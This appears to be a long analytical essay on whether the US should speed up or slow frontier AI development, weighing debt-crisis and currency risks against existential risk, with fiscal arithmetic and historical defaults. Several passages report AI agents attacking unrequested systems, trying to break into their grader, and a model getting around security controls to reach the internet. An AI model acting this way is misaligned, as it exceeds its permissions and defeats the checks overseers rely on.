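# How to weigh national economic and geopolitical risks against existential risk when deciding how fast to develop AI

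## The choice about speed and the risks on each side

Companies can build artificial intelligence (AI) faster or slower, and governments can push them either way. Advocates of speed argue that a country with heavy debts, a weakening currency or a rising rival soon needs transformative AI, meaning AI that could change economic growth, science and military power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Their opponents say that moving faster increases existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and that either outcome would outweigh anything one country could gain. Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, has said that AI will solve the US debt, with a "slight chance of killing us".

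On Nikhil Kamath's podcast, in an episode that aired on November 30, 2025, Musk called AI and robotics "pretty much the only thing that's going to solve the U.S. debt crisis" (Pringle, 2025, *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’*). He expected machines to raise output faster than the government could expand the money supply, and guessed that this would happen within three years. Prices would then fall, interest rates would drop to zero and the debt would become a smaller problem. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that he was "1,000%" certain of national bankruptcy without AI and robots. He had hoped that his federal cost-cutting drive would allow time for them to arrive. He made the claim again in October (Stan, 2026, *Musk tells Isaacson only AI and robots can fix US debt*). The debt stood at $39.5 trillion in July, according to Fortune (2026).

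The second half of the remark is milder than what Musk has said elsewhere. Fortune (2024) reported in October that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI going bad, though that phrase may cover outcomes in which people survive. Both halves also compare a world with AI to a world without it. If Musk is right about the debt, the United States needs AI and robots at some point, but it is a separate question how much worse off it would be if they came a year later. His comment about buying time is more relevant to that question than the remark is.

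### Who can change the speed, and by how much

Development speed is how soon frontier AI, the most capable models at the time, reaches a given level of capability. A slowdown is any deliberate delay in reaching that level, from a slower pace to a temporary halt.

Laboratories have the most direct control over the pace of AI development. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, when a model acquires its basic abilities. The delay is at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on stronger models.

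Governments could impose longer waits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a US law with an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. During that time, a developer could not use a much more capable model to help develop later models, except for safety work. Regulators could also block a training run, an internal use or a release. Groups of states could in principle have the widest reach, but they have set up the least so far. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and with encouraging further cooperation.

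A delay at one laboratory can hold back the frontier for less time than the delay itself lasts. If a laboratory with a one-month lead over its closest rival waits six weeks, the rival catches up after a month and sets the frontier from then on, so the frontier is delayed by only a month. The laboratory can also recover some of the lost time through other work. UA.News reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research is continuing and will offset part of the postponement.

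The proposals range from two weeks at one company to the "extra year or two" that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hopes to gain before models reach critical levels of capability. A change of one year falls within that range, which is one reason to ask whether to build AI a year faster or slower rather than whether to build it at all. Another reason is that few of the people who control AI development are offering to stop. Amodei calls a stop "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

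If transformative AI will arrive with or without a one-year delay, the delay postpones its benefits by a year. The loss from slowing down is then a year of those benefits, plus any irreversible harm during the wait, such as deaths from diseases that AI would have cured, rather than the whole future value of AI. By the same logic, advocates of caution can't credit a one-year delay with removing the whole danger.

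The value of a year's delay, however, depends on when it happens. Amodei thinks the early proposals for a pause, in 2023, made little sense because developers could have done little with the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their makers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models give researchers far more to work with. His case for delay thus depends on laboratories spending the time on safety research.

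### Building new AI and spreading the AI that exists

Adoption is the speed at which firms, hospitals and public offices put existing models to use. A company has to buy the tools, rearrange its work around them and train its staff before its output rises, and only then does the government collect more tax. Much of the economic gain could therefore come from spreading existing models, even if no more capable models are developed. The Dwarkesh Podcast's interview with Amodei treats the diffusion of AI through the economy separately from how soon far more capable systems will arrive.

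Anthropic's behaviour in the autumn of 2026 shows how far a developer can separate deployment from development. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about the company, points out that Anthropic released new models on September 22 and November 9 while holding back the training of a later one. Anthropic's 14-day rule restricts research on stronger models but does not restrict ordinary customers. A government could go further and subsidise adoption while slowing development.

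The separation has limits. Musk's argument relies on robots at a scale that no country has reached, and Amodei's hope that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years also relies on more capable systems than today's. Military and cyber strength may depend more on having the best model than on how many offices use an ordinary one. The Arab News columnist Mohamed Chebaro argues that a slowdown would significantly affect the direction and cost of the boom in data centres, which are being built in expectation of stronger models. Anyone who claims a national benefit from speed should therefore say how much of it needs the next model and how much needs only wider use of current ones.

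### National risks and existential risk

A debt crisis, a currency collapse or defeat by a rival mainly harms one country, though trade and finance spread some of the damage abroad. Human extinction, one of the outcomes included in existential risk, would kill all eight billion people alive and prevent later generations from existing. People have rebuilt their countries after defaults, devaluations and lost wars, often within a generation, but extinction would leave nobody to rebuild or learn from the mistake.

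At first sight, the evidence on national losses is far better than the evidence on extinction. Economists can study many past defaults and currency crises, but humans have never gone extinct, so researchers have to estimate that risk from theory, expert judgement and much smaller incidents. Amodei, for example, gives great weight to the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The incident is direct evidence that developers can lose control of agents, but the larger attack is an extrapolation, and getting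 from that attack to human extinction requires an even larger one.

History supports the case for speed less than it seems to, though. Economists can use past defaults to estimate how much a debt crisis hurts, but not whether transformative AI would prevent one, because no indebted country has ever had such a technology. There is little evidence about how the speed of AI development affects either kind of risk.

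The two kinds of risk also overlap. If a rival state used a lead in AI to impose permanent rule on the rest of the world, the loss would be existential under the definition above, even if nobody died. Amodei has a similar danger in mind when he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A fair comparison has to separate the risk of permanent rule from the ordinary losses of coming second, such as lost exports or a weaker bargaining position, and count each only once.

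### Baseline, expected value and marginal effect

A baseline is what would happen without the choice being considered. For a decision about how fast to develop AI, the baseline already includes AI, whatever rivals will do anyway, and any delays that laboratories have already adopted. An expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The marginal effect of a choice is how much it changes the expected value relative to the baseline.

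Suppose a country could develop AI a year sooner. All the numbers in this example are invented. A debt crisis counts as one unit of loss, and extinction counts as 100.

| | Probability at baseline | Probability if AI comes a year sooner | Size of the loss | Change in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt crisis | 20% | 18% | 1 | −0.02 |
| Extinction | 5% | 5.1% | 100 | +0.10 |

Bringing AI forward prevents 0.02 units of expected harm and adds 0.10, so the country should keep to the baseline. If the extra speed raised extinction risk by only 0.01 of a percentage point, it would add only 0.01 units and the faster course would be better. The break-even point is 0.02 of a percentage point. The 5% doesn't affect this comparison, because nearly all of it is present whichever course the country takes. For the same reason, the full national debt shouldn't count in favour of speed. The figure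 of 100 does affect the result, and it contains a moral judgement about how bad extinction is. A reader who would put it at a million gets a very different answer from the same probabilities.

The example assumes that the pace of development changes the risk. Amodei thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who wants more caution than Anthropic offers, thinks Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for future ones. If he is right,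 a short delay spent on present methods would lower the risk by less than Amodei hopes, which could be a reason for a longer delay or for different research during it.

### The dispute over pacing in 2026

Amodei's phrase comes from "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it within hours, according to Fortune (2026), and later paused some of their training. Some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses, which also followed incidents in which the companies' agents had acted against real targets. One popular AI commentator asked the labs to act before the next loss of control. No formal agreement bound anyone. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, likened the mood in August to a caution flag in motor racing, and thought firmer rules might come from a White House plan to vet frontier models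 before wide release or from a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry standards body.

In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what poorly controlled agents might do. He proposed outside evaluators inside each laboratory, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. The newspaper Mint reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Musk backed broader caution. Musk evidently believes both that AI is needed to rescue the public finances and that it should be developed more carefully. The same month, OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. The company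 later said the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

President Donald Trump replied that the United States must not lose the race to China. In a post that Chebaro quotes, he called the warnings a "SICK conspiracy" and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China". The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, instead described the warnings as a "Cold War playbook" aimed at Beijing. Trump's objection is serious, since a rival may use any time that a leader gives up, but judging its weight requires an estimate of how much of the American lead a given delay would use up, and he did not supply one. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. He would combine pacing at home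 with tighter controls on chip exports. The White House has not rejected every safeguard. By Amodei's account, its Accord on Super Intelligence, which it agreed with leading AI companies in September, recommends steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators.

On November 30 Amodei published his second essay, which discusses the delay to Anthropic's next model and outlines a law. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, and says it will extend the delay if progress by January falls short. Hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems but calls for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards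 before passing each capability threshold. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference is in who decides, since OpenAI relies on agreement among laboratories and Amodei relies on law. Neither plan would halt development, and OpenAI's does not specify where the first limit should lie or who would check it.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much any of this has slowed the frontier. Tech Trenches objects that only Anthropic knows its original training date and only Anthropic decides when the wait is over. The company had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market filing of October 26, well before the essay presented it as a safety measure. The blogger accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. OpenAI similarly complains that it makes costly safety decisions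 without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards. Amodei proposes a federal law that would set binding minimum standards and let states go further. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift.

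## Estimate what faster AI would do to public debt

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecasts the federal budget for the US Congress, assuming that tax and spending laws stay broadly the same. CBO (2026) expects debt held by the public to rise from 101% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2026 to 120% in 2036, above the record of 106% set in 1946. CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) puts this debt at $32.1 trillion in 2026 and $56.2 trillion in 2036. Newspapers usually quote a larger total, now about $40 trillion, which includes money the Treasury owes to other parts of the government. Economists usually leave that money out of the debt ratio, which is debt held by the public divided by annual GDP.

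The CBO forecast is slightly out of date. CBO settled its economic assumptions in late 2025 and expected higher tariffs to cut deficits by $3.0 trillion over ten years, but the Supreme Court has since ordered the government to repay roughly $100 billion of tariff revenue, according to Pringle (2026), in *Trump plans to grow his way out of $40 trillion debt crisis*. The forecast already assumes that AI will add 0.1 of a percentage point to annual growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over the next decade, according to Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* An advocate of faster AI development has to show how much it would add to that.

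### The debt equation

Each year the government owes interest on its existing debt, at an average rate r. It also borrows to cover its primary deficit, which is spending minus revenue, leaving out interest. Meanwhile GDP grows at a rate g. Interest multiplies last year's debt ratio by (1 + r) and growth divides it by (1 + g), so the change over the year is:

**Change in debt ratio = (r − g)/(1 + g) × last year's debt ratio + primary deficit as a share of GDP**

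The two rates must either both include inflation or both leave it out. Dynan and Elmendorf (2025) use the same formula in *Putting US Fiscal Policy on a Sustainable Path* and note that it is approximate because it omits some of the government's financial transactions.

The formula closely matches CBO's figures for 2027. The year begins with a debt ratio of 100.6%. The government pays about 3.5% on its debt while GDP in current dollars grows by 4.4%, and that gap lowers the ratio by 0.9 points. The primary deficit of 2.3% of GDP raises it, for a net rise of 1.4 points, against 1.5 in CBO's table. The gap closes during the decade, and by 2036 the average interest rate is about 4.0%, slightly above the 3.8% at which GDP grows in a typical year after 2027.

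Suppose the debt ratio is 100% and both rates are 4%, so the first term is zero. If growth rises to 5% and the interest rate stays at 4%, the term becomes (4% − 5%)/1.05, or −0.95%, and the ratio falls by about one point that year, before any effect on tax revenue. In 2007, when the ratio was only 35%, an extra point of growth would have lowered it by about a third of a point. A larger debt therefore increases both the benefit of faster growth, as the advocates of speed suppose, and the harm from higher interest rates.

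Growth alone has not kept the debt ratio down in recent years. From 2008 through 2024, the growth rate exceeded the interest rate on federal debt by an average of 1.8 percentage points, according to Dynan and Elmendorf. That gap alone would have shrunk the debt ratio, but primary deficits averaged 4.6% of GDP and the ratio rose to 98%. In the previous 45 years, the gap averaged only 0.4 points, but the ratio stayed below 50% because primary deficits averaged 0.1% of GDP.

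### What an AI boom could do to the deficit

Anyone who hopes to outgrow the debt therefore needs AI to reduce the primary deficit too. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) modelled this for the Brookings Institution in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*. They first considered a conventional boom, in which productivity rises across the economy as it has in past good decades. In their model, a once-in-a-generation boom cuts the annual deficit in 2036 by about five points of GDP, to roughly 2%. That saves over $2 trillion a year and turns the primary deficit into a surplus. "Here, the techno-optimists are validated," the economists write, a line quoted in Pringle (2026), *Elon Musk says AI is the only way to fix*.

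They then asked how an AI boom might differ from a conventional one, with separate scenarios for disruption to jobs, improvements in health, and all effects combined. Bove (2026) gives the sizes of several effects in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*. Better medicine could leave 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036, who would all be entitled to pensions and health care. About 6 million fewer people might be working, which would reduce tax receipts and raise spending on food and disability support. Income would move from wages to profits, which the US taxes more lightly. Interest costs would rise by about $60 billion by 2036, and an AI arms race could add more than $350 billion to defence spending over the decade.

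Together these effects cancel between half and two-thirds of the $2.2 trillion gain, leaving $0.7 trillion to $1.1 trillion in a year when CBO expects a deficit of $3.1 trillion. Harris and his colleagues stress that the assumed growth rate matters far more than anything else in the model, so a reader who expects much faster growth will expect a much better budget. The effect of longer lives is worth treating separately, because it is bad for the budget but would not count as a harm when comparing the wider benefits and dangers of AI.

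The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, published a somewhat more hopeful estimate in May 2026. In its model, productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years, up from 1.8% a year over the past decade, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo, 2026) reports that 2.5% was the median forecast among surveyed economists. If the economy stays at full employment, the debt ratio in 2035 is 100.3%, compared with 118% without the surge, and debt stops growing relative to the economy. If many people leave the workforce and the government pays each of them $5,500 a year, about what it spends on an unemployed worker now, the ratio reaches 108%. If it pays each of them $42,000 a year, similar to the average value of retirement benefits, the ratio reaches 112%. That scenario loses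 about two-thirds of the gain, as does Brookings' worst case. The larger payments account for only about 4 of the nearly 12 points lost, and most of the rest comes from having fewer people at work.

Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports on another Yale study, from July, which found that if GDP grows by 3.3% a year while the share going to workers falls, federal revenue in 2030 is $216 billion higher. CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion that year, about ten times as much. The top federal income tax rate on wages is 37%, compared with 21% on corporate profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains, and many investors hold their assets in accounts that are taxed lightly or not at all. Congress could raise taxes on capital, and might well do so if AI were taking people's jobs, but part of the extra revenue would then come from a tax rise, which enthusiasts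 for growth hope to avoid.

The last technology boom partly supports both sides. Bove reports that federal revenue rose by 2.2% of GDP in the 1990s, with capital gains taxes contributing the most, so a boom that mostly benefits investors can still help the Treasury for a while. The deficit fell by about 60% between 1992 and 2002, but the gains were gone within a decade.

### Why spending matters more than revenue

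In projections by Dynan and her colleagues, faster productivity growth lowers the ratio of debt to GDP mainly because public spending falls behind GDP. They added half a percentage point to annual productivity growth for 30 years, which leaves GDP about 16% higher at the end. The debt ratio in the 2050s is then 39 points lower than the 175% in CBO's long-range forecast. Spending accounts for 30 of those points. Another 7 come from the larger economy, after allowing for higher interest on existing debt, and only 2 come from revenue, which grows slightly faster than GDP.

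Spending falls behind for two reasons. The law ties existing retirees' pensions to prices, so faster wage growth doesn't raise them. Under CBO's methods, much other spending, such as defence, transport and research, also grows more slowly than the economy for the first ten years. The forecast therefore depends on Congress letting public services and pensioners' incomes shrink relative to the rest of the economy, which it has seldom done for long. Federal revenue has shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades, and spending outside the largest benefit programmes has been similarly stable. For this reason, Dynan and her colleagues warn that the improvement may be "at least partly illusory".

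Kent Smetters is more pessimistic. He directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania group that analyses federal policy, and told Pringle that growing out of the debt is "pretty clearly" not feasible, and that even doubling AI's effect on productivity "barely moves the balance". The government calculates each new retiree's pension from wages, which rise with productivity, so pension spending would rise too. It would also have to pay doctors more to keep them treating patients in public programmes, because private patients could afford to pay more.

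Dynan and her colleagues agree with Smetters about new pensions, but they still find substantial relief because existing pensions don't rise with wages and because they take CBO's rules for other spending largely as given. Smetters gave no figures in his interview, so their detailed estimate deserves more weight on what current law implies, but his instinct about what governments do fits the historical record better.

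The effect on debt also depends on who receives the new income. When Dynan and her colleagues doubled the extra productivity growth to a full point but gave all the new income to wealthy owners of capital, the debt ratio fell by 49 points. When wealthy workers shared in the gains, it fell by 94 points. In their model, the government collects 15% of the extra income when it all goes to capital, but 25.9% when it is a mix of capital and labor income. That difference helps the public finances almost as much as an additional half-point of growth every year for three decades.

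### Why interest rates may rise with growth

The earlier example, in which one extra point of growth took a point off the debt ratio, assumed a constant interest rate, but there are good reasons to think the rate would rise. Companies that expect AI to be profitable want to borrow for data centres and power stations, which competes with the government's own borrowing. Households that expect higher incomes, and people whose shares have gone up, tend to spend more and save less. With more borrowers and fewer savers, lenders can charge more. Much of this depends on what people expect, so interest rates could rise before AI has delivered any extra tax revenue.

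CBO assumes that interest rates rise by roughly as much as productivity growth does. As Dynan and Elmendorf point out, (r − g) in the debt equation then changes little, and faster growth helps only by shrinking the primary deficit. If rates did not rise at all, the 39-point improvement would be 12 points larger. Rates might stay down if, for example, foreign investors sent more money to a booming United States.

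The Brookings economists seem to expect a smaller rise in interest rates than CBO's rule implies. Their $60 billion is equivalent to a rise of about a tenth of a percentage point on a debt of $56 trillion, whereas a full point would cost more than $500 billion a year. Part of the gap may be because a boom also leaves the government with less debt to pay interest on. The Trump administration instead assumes lower interest rates, along with growth of 3% a year and higher tariffs, and projects that the deficit will halve within ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026). But an investment boom strong enough to raise growth by a point seems unlikely to lower interest rates.

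The boom may not have begun yet, either. Labour productivity grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but most of that may reflect companies working their existing staff and equipment harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco adjusted for this and estimated that total factor productivity grew by just 0.07%, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

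### The debt cost of starting a year later

All of these studies compare an economy that has an AI boom with one that doesn't. A one-year delay is a much smaller change, and the debt equation can roughly estimate its effect on debt. In a simplified version of the US budget, debt starts at 100% of GDP, GDP grows 4% a year, and the interest rate is 4%. Revenue is 17.5% of GDP and spending other than interest is 19.5%, which leaves a primary deficit of 2%. Without the AI boost, debt reaches 120% of GDP after ten years, much as CBO projects. To model the delay, we can assume that AI adds one percentage point to annual growth for ten years, beginning in either year 1 or year 2.

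| Interest rate during the boom | Spending other than interest | Debt ratio after 10 years, boom from year 1 | Debt ratio after 10 years, boom from year 2 | Cost of the delay after 10 years | Cost of the delay after 11 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 4% | Keeps to planned dollar amounts | 100.4% | 103.0% | 2.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Rises to 5% | Keeps to planned dollar amounts | 110.1% | 111.9% | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
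| Stays at 4% | Grows with GDP | 110.0% | 110.9% | 0.9 points | −0.2 points |
| Rises to 5% | Grows with GDP | 120.0% | 120.0% | 0 | 0 |

After 11 years the two economies are the same size, because each has had ten years of faster growth. But the one that waited had a GDP about 1% lower in each of the first ten years, so its government collected less tax. At a tax take of 17.5%, the shortfall adds up to about 1.75% of a year's GDP, which accounts for most of the lasting cost in the first two rows. If Congress raises spending in step with GDP, lower spending offsets the lost revenue and the lasting cost disappears.

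CBO's treatment is closest to the second row. That row slightly understates the boom's fiscal benefit, because the Treasury replaces its old debt gradually and would not pay the higher rate on all of it at once. The behaviour of past Congresses is closer to the third and fourth rows. The lasting cost of delaying this boom by a year is therefore between zero and about two points of GDP, and two points is roughly $640 billion in today's economy. A longer boom would raise the figure. If AI added a point to growth for 30 years and spending stayed as planned, waiting a year would leave the debt ratio about 5 points higher at the end.

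Musk and others expect AI to add far more than one point to growth. Suppose it adds five points for ten years and spending stays at its planned amounts. If interest rates rise by the same amount, the debt ratio falls to 77% after ten years, or to 84% with a year's delay. If rates don't rise, it falls to 41%, or to 50% with the delay. The delay now adds 7 to 9 points to the ratio, but the ratio is still far below today's level. So a reader who expects more powerful AI will estimate a higher dollar cost for a year's delay, but the delay will matter less to whether the country can carry its debt.

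A one-year slowdown in frontier AI development would probably delay growth by less than a year, since businesses would keep adopting existing models. If AI arrived somewhat more slowly, the government could even save money. Dynan and her colleagues point out that when demand for a skill falls gradually, some workers retire and newcomers choose other careers, so fewer people lose their jobs and need support.

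However, a slowdown might hurt investment immediately. Pringle reports that the bank BNP Paribas raised its forecast for US growth over the course of 2026 from 2.1% to 2.6% because companies had announced more spending on AI infrastructure. If a pause reduced growth by half a percentage point for one year, the debt ratio would rise by about half a point, before counting any loss of productivity. Some of the spending would return when the pause ended, and Smetters expects the investment boom to last only about three to five years anyway.

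The strongest argument for hurrying is that a fiscal crisis could arrive before AI does. In such a crisis, investors refuse to hold a government's debt at ordinary interest rates, rates jump, and the government has to cut spending or raise taxes quickly. Musk wrote in August that the timing would be close. That month, investors demanded more than 5.3% to hold 30-year Treasury bonds, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, bought back $4 billion or more of debt outside the normal schedule. In May 2025, Dynan and Elmendorf had found that yields were within their range of the past few decades. They thought the probability of a near-term crisis was hard to assess because investors can lose confidence quickly.

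A year's delay would leave the country exposed to a debt crisis for at most one more year, and probably less. In the table, the first year of the boom lowers the debt ratio by about a point at best, which is unlikely to change many investors' minds. They might care more about whether the boom is coming at all, but a short, explained delay need not change that belief much. Smetters thinks there is time for "rational discussions" about the debt, and he worries more about promising markets a growth miracle and failing to produce it. How much a crisis would reduce output and living standards is a separate question from how likely a delay is to cause one.

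### Taxes and spending cuts that would do the same

Congress could offset the debt added by a year's delay with ordinary fiscal policy. Removing 1.8 points from the debt ratio over ten years takes about 0.18% of GDP a year, which in 2026 is some $57 billion, or 1% of federal revenue. Even the 2.6 points in the table's most expensive case would take about $83 billion a year. These sums exclude the income that households and companies would lose from a delay. That loss is larger, and no tax rise can make up for it.

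Dynan and Elmendorf estimated what it would take to stop the debt ratio from rising. Assuming a gap of 1.5% of GDP, they calculated that Congress could close it with tax rises and spending cuts of about $450 billion a year, eight times the $57 billion. These measures would be in addition to letting the 2017 tax cuts expire, enacting no benefit increases as incomes rose, and letting annual appropriations shrink relative to GDP. Congress has reduced the deficit by a similar amount before, by 2% of GDP between 1986 and 1988.

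The task has become harder since then. A 2025 budget act added $4.7 trillion to CBO's deficit projections for the following decade, about eight times what a year's delay costs in the table's second row. Angelo estimates that the country now needs $827 billion in tax rises and spending cuts.

Many people think Congress will never do this. *Faster growth is the key to tackling America's debt crisis* (2026), an essay from a start-up advocacy group whose corporate advisers include Amazon and Meta, argues that faster growth would be "far easier to enact" than a balanced budget. The US economy grew by an average of 3.5% a year from 1947 through 2000, but by only about 2% a year over the past two decades. If it had grown by 3.5% a year since 2005, with the same federal spending, the debt today would be $20 trillion to $22 trillion rather than $39 trillion. Recent politics supports the pessimism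 about Congress. Trump and Bessent both say the country can grow out of its debt, and voters have not become noticeably keener on higher taxes or lower benefits over the past half-century, even though median incomes have risen by more than 50%.

The essay's arithmetic, like the top two rows of the table, holds federal spending fixed while GDP grows. A Congress that won't cut spending or raise taxes may be just as unwilling to let pensions and public services fall behind the rest of the economy for decades. It would also have to avoid using the windfall for tax cuts. Congress would still face these choices if the economy grew faster, though they would be less painful because people's incomes would be rising.

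The post-war growth rate would also be hard to repeat. Dynan and Elmendorf note that, before the recent surge in immigration, the labour force was growing a percentage point more slowly than in the 1980s and 1990s. The essay itself recommends research funding, easier access to capital, skilled immigration and lighter regulation. A government could pursue most of these while laboratories spent an extra year on their most capable models.

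If Congress does nothing, the debt ratio will keep rising until something else stops it, and AI may be the best hope of that. This is a good reason to want AI to arrive and businesses to adopt it. But getting AI a year sooner would still lower the ratio by no more than the two points or so in the table, unless the crisis happens to fall in that year. Riedl (2026), in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*, warns Congress against counting on AI to fix the deficit. The eventual tax rises and spending cuts get larger every year that Congress waits, whatever AI labs do.

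## Estimate the cost of currency trouble and relative economic decline

If investors lost confidence in American debt before AI could help, the damage would depend on how the crisis unfolded and which currency the government had borrowed in. Because governments repay old bonds by selling new ones, higher interest rates soon widen the deficit, which gives lenders another reason to worry. Foreigners who sell a country's bonds usually sell its currency too. As the currency falls, imports cost more and inflation rises.

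Eichengreen (2005), in *Sterling’s Past, Dollar’s Future*, described how this might happen to the United States. He began with a formula for the debt that a country owes to the rest of the world, after subtracting what it owns abroad. The current account deficit is roughly the amount by which a country's payments to foreigners exceed its receipts from them. If that deficit stays constant as a share of GDP, net foreign debt settles at:

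**Net foreign debt as a share of GDP = current account deficit as a share of GDP ÷ growth rate of GDP in current prices**

With a deficit of 5% of GDP and growth of 5% in current prices, the debt settles at 100% of GDP. If foreigners will hold only half that much, the country must either halve its deficit or double its growth, which it could do by raising inflation from 2% to 7%. In Eichengreen's account, investors push inflation up by selling dollars. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can then accept the inflation, so that lenders get back dollars that buy less, or raise interest rates sharply, at the risk of a recession and a financial crisis. More than twenty years later, no such crisis has happened, so lenders can evidently stay patient for a long time.

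A government that borrows in its own currency can always create the money to repay its lenders, though inflation may reduce what that money is worth. If a country instead owes $100 billion and its currency, the peso, falls from ten to the dollar to twenty, its debt doubles from 1 trillion pesos to 2 trillion, while the government still collects its taxes in pesos. Eichengreen notes that a falling dollar has the opposite effect on the United States, because Americans mostly owe dollars and own assets in other currencies.

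### What past crises cost

Greece had no currency of its own to devalue and could not create the euros it owed. When investors stopped lending to it in 2010, it took emergency loans from European governments and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in return for tax rises, pension reforms and spending cuts. Private lenders later accepted a 53.5% write-down. In 2015 the government temporarily closed the banks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day.

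Greek GDP fell by 27% from peak to trough, and unemployment reached 28%, according to EUI's *Greece*, an essay by Georgios Papakonstantinou, the finance minister who signed the first bailout. US output fell about as far in the Great Depression but recovered much faster. *Out of the abyss* (Sanfey and Sourvanos, 2026) puts Greek GDP per head at about $42,000 before the crisis, $31,000 in 2013 and nearly $38,000 in 2024, adjusted for prices. Joining those points with straight lines gives a total shortfall from the pre-crisis level of about $110,000 per person by 2024, or more than two and a half years of income at the peak. That overstates the cost of the crisis, because heavy borrowing had inflated the peak. Papakonstantinou also blames excessive austerity, a late debt restructuring and constant threats to expel Greece from the euro. He isn't a neutral judge, but if he is even partly right,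 better decisions would have prevented much of the loss.

Most countries that default are poorer than Greece. Farah-Yacoub, Graf von Luckner and Reinhart (2024), in *The Social Costs of Sovereign Default*, studied 221 defaults on foreign debt between 1815 and 2020. They compared each defaulter with a weighted mix of countries that had been on a similar path but did not default. On average, defaulters' GDP per head was 8.5% below the comparison group's within three years and nearly 20% below after ten. Defaulters regained their old income by about the fourth year, so most of the later gap is growth they missed. After a decade, life expectancy was 1.1 years lower than in the comparison group, and five more infants died per 1,000 births.

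Economists disagree about how much of this the defaults caused. *The aftermath of sovereign debt crises* (Esteves, Kenny and Lennard) notes that some researchers find large and lasting losses, while others find only brief ones or none. A failing economy can cause a default as well as result from one, and in the 221 cases growth usually slowed the year before. If defaults caused the whole average gap, the loss would add up to about 1.1 years of GDP over the decade, or some $35 trillion for the United States. If a year's delay in AI raised the chance of such a crisis by one percentage point, the expected loss would be about $350 billion. The US would probably lose less than the average defaulter, because it borrows in dollars.

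Britain after 1945 is a closer match, since it too had borrowed in its own currency and foreigners held that currency as savings. It still devalued the pound in 1949 and 1967 and needed an IMF bailout in 1976. In the "stop-go" years between, the economy could not grow for long before Britain was paying foreigners more than it received from them, which put pressure on the pound. Chatham House's *The dollar will decline, not fall* (2026) traces this history but attributes much of the pound's fall to loose monetary policy and high inflation. With tighter policy, Britain might have faced higher borrowing costs instead.

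Britain's economy did not collapse as Greece's did, so its loss can't be calculated in the same way. Output per head rose over most of the period, though more slowly than in France or West Germany, and sterling's troubles explain only some of that difference. Sterling also declined slowly, from more than half of the world's foreign exchange reserves in 1949 to 36% in 1957, by Eichengreen's figures. The historian Catherine Schenk argues in *The Decline of Sterling* that the currency's international role took thirty years to end partly because other countries wanted it to continue.

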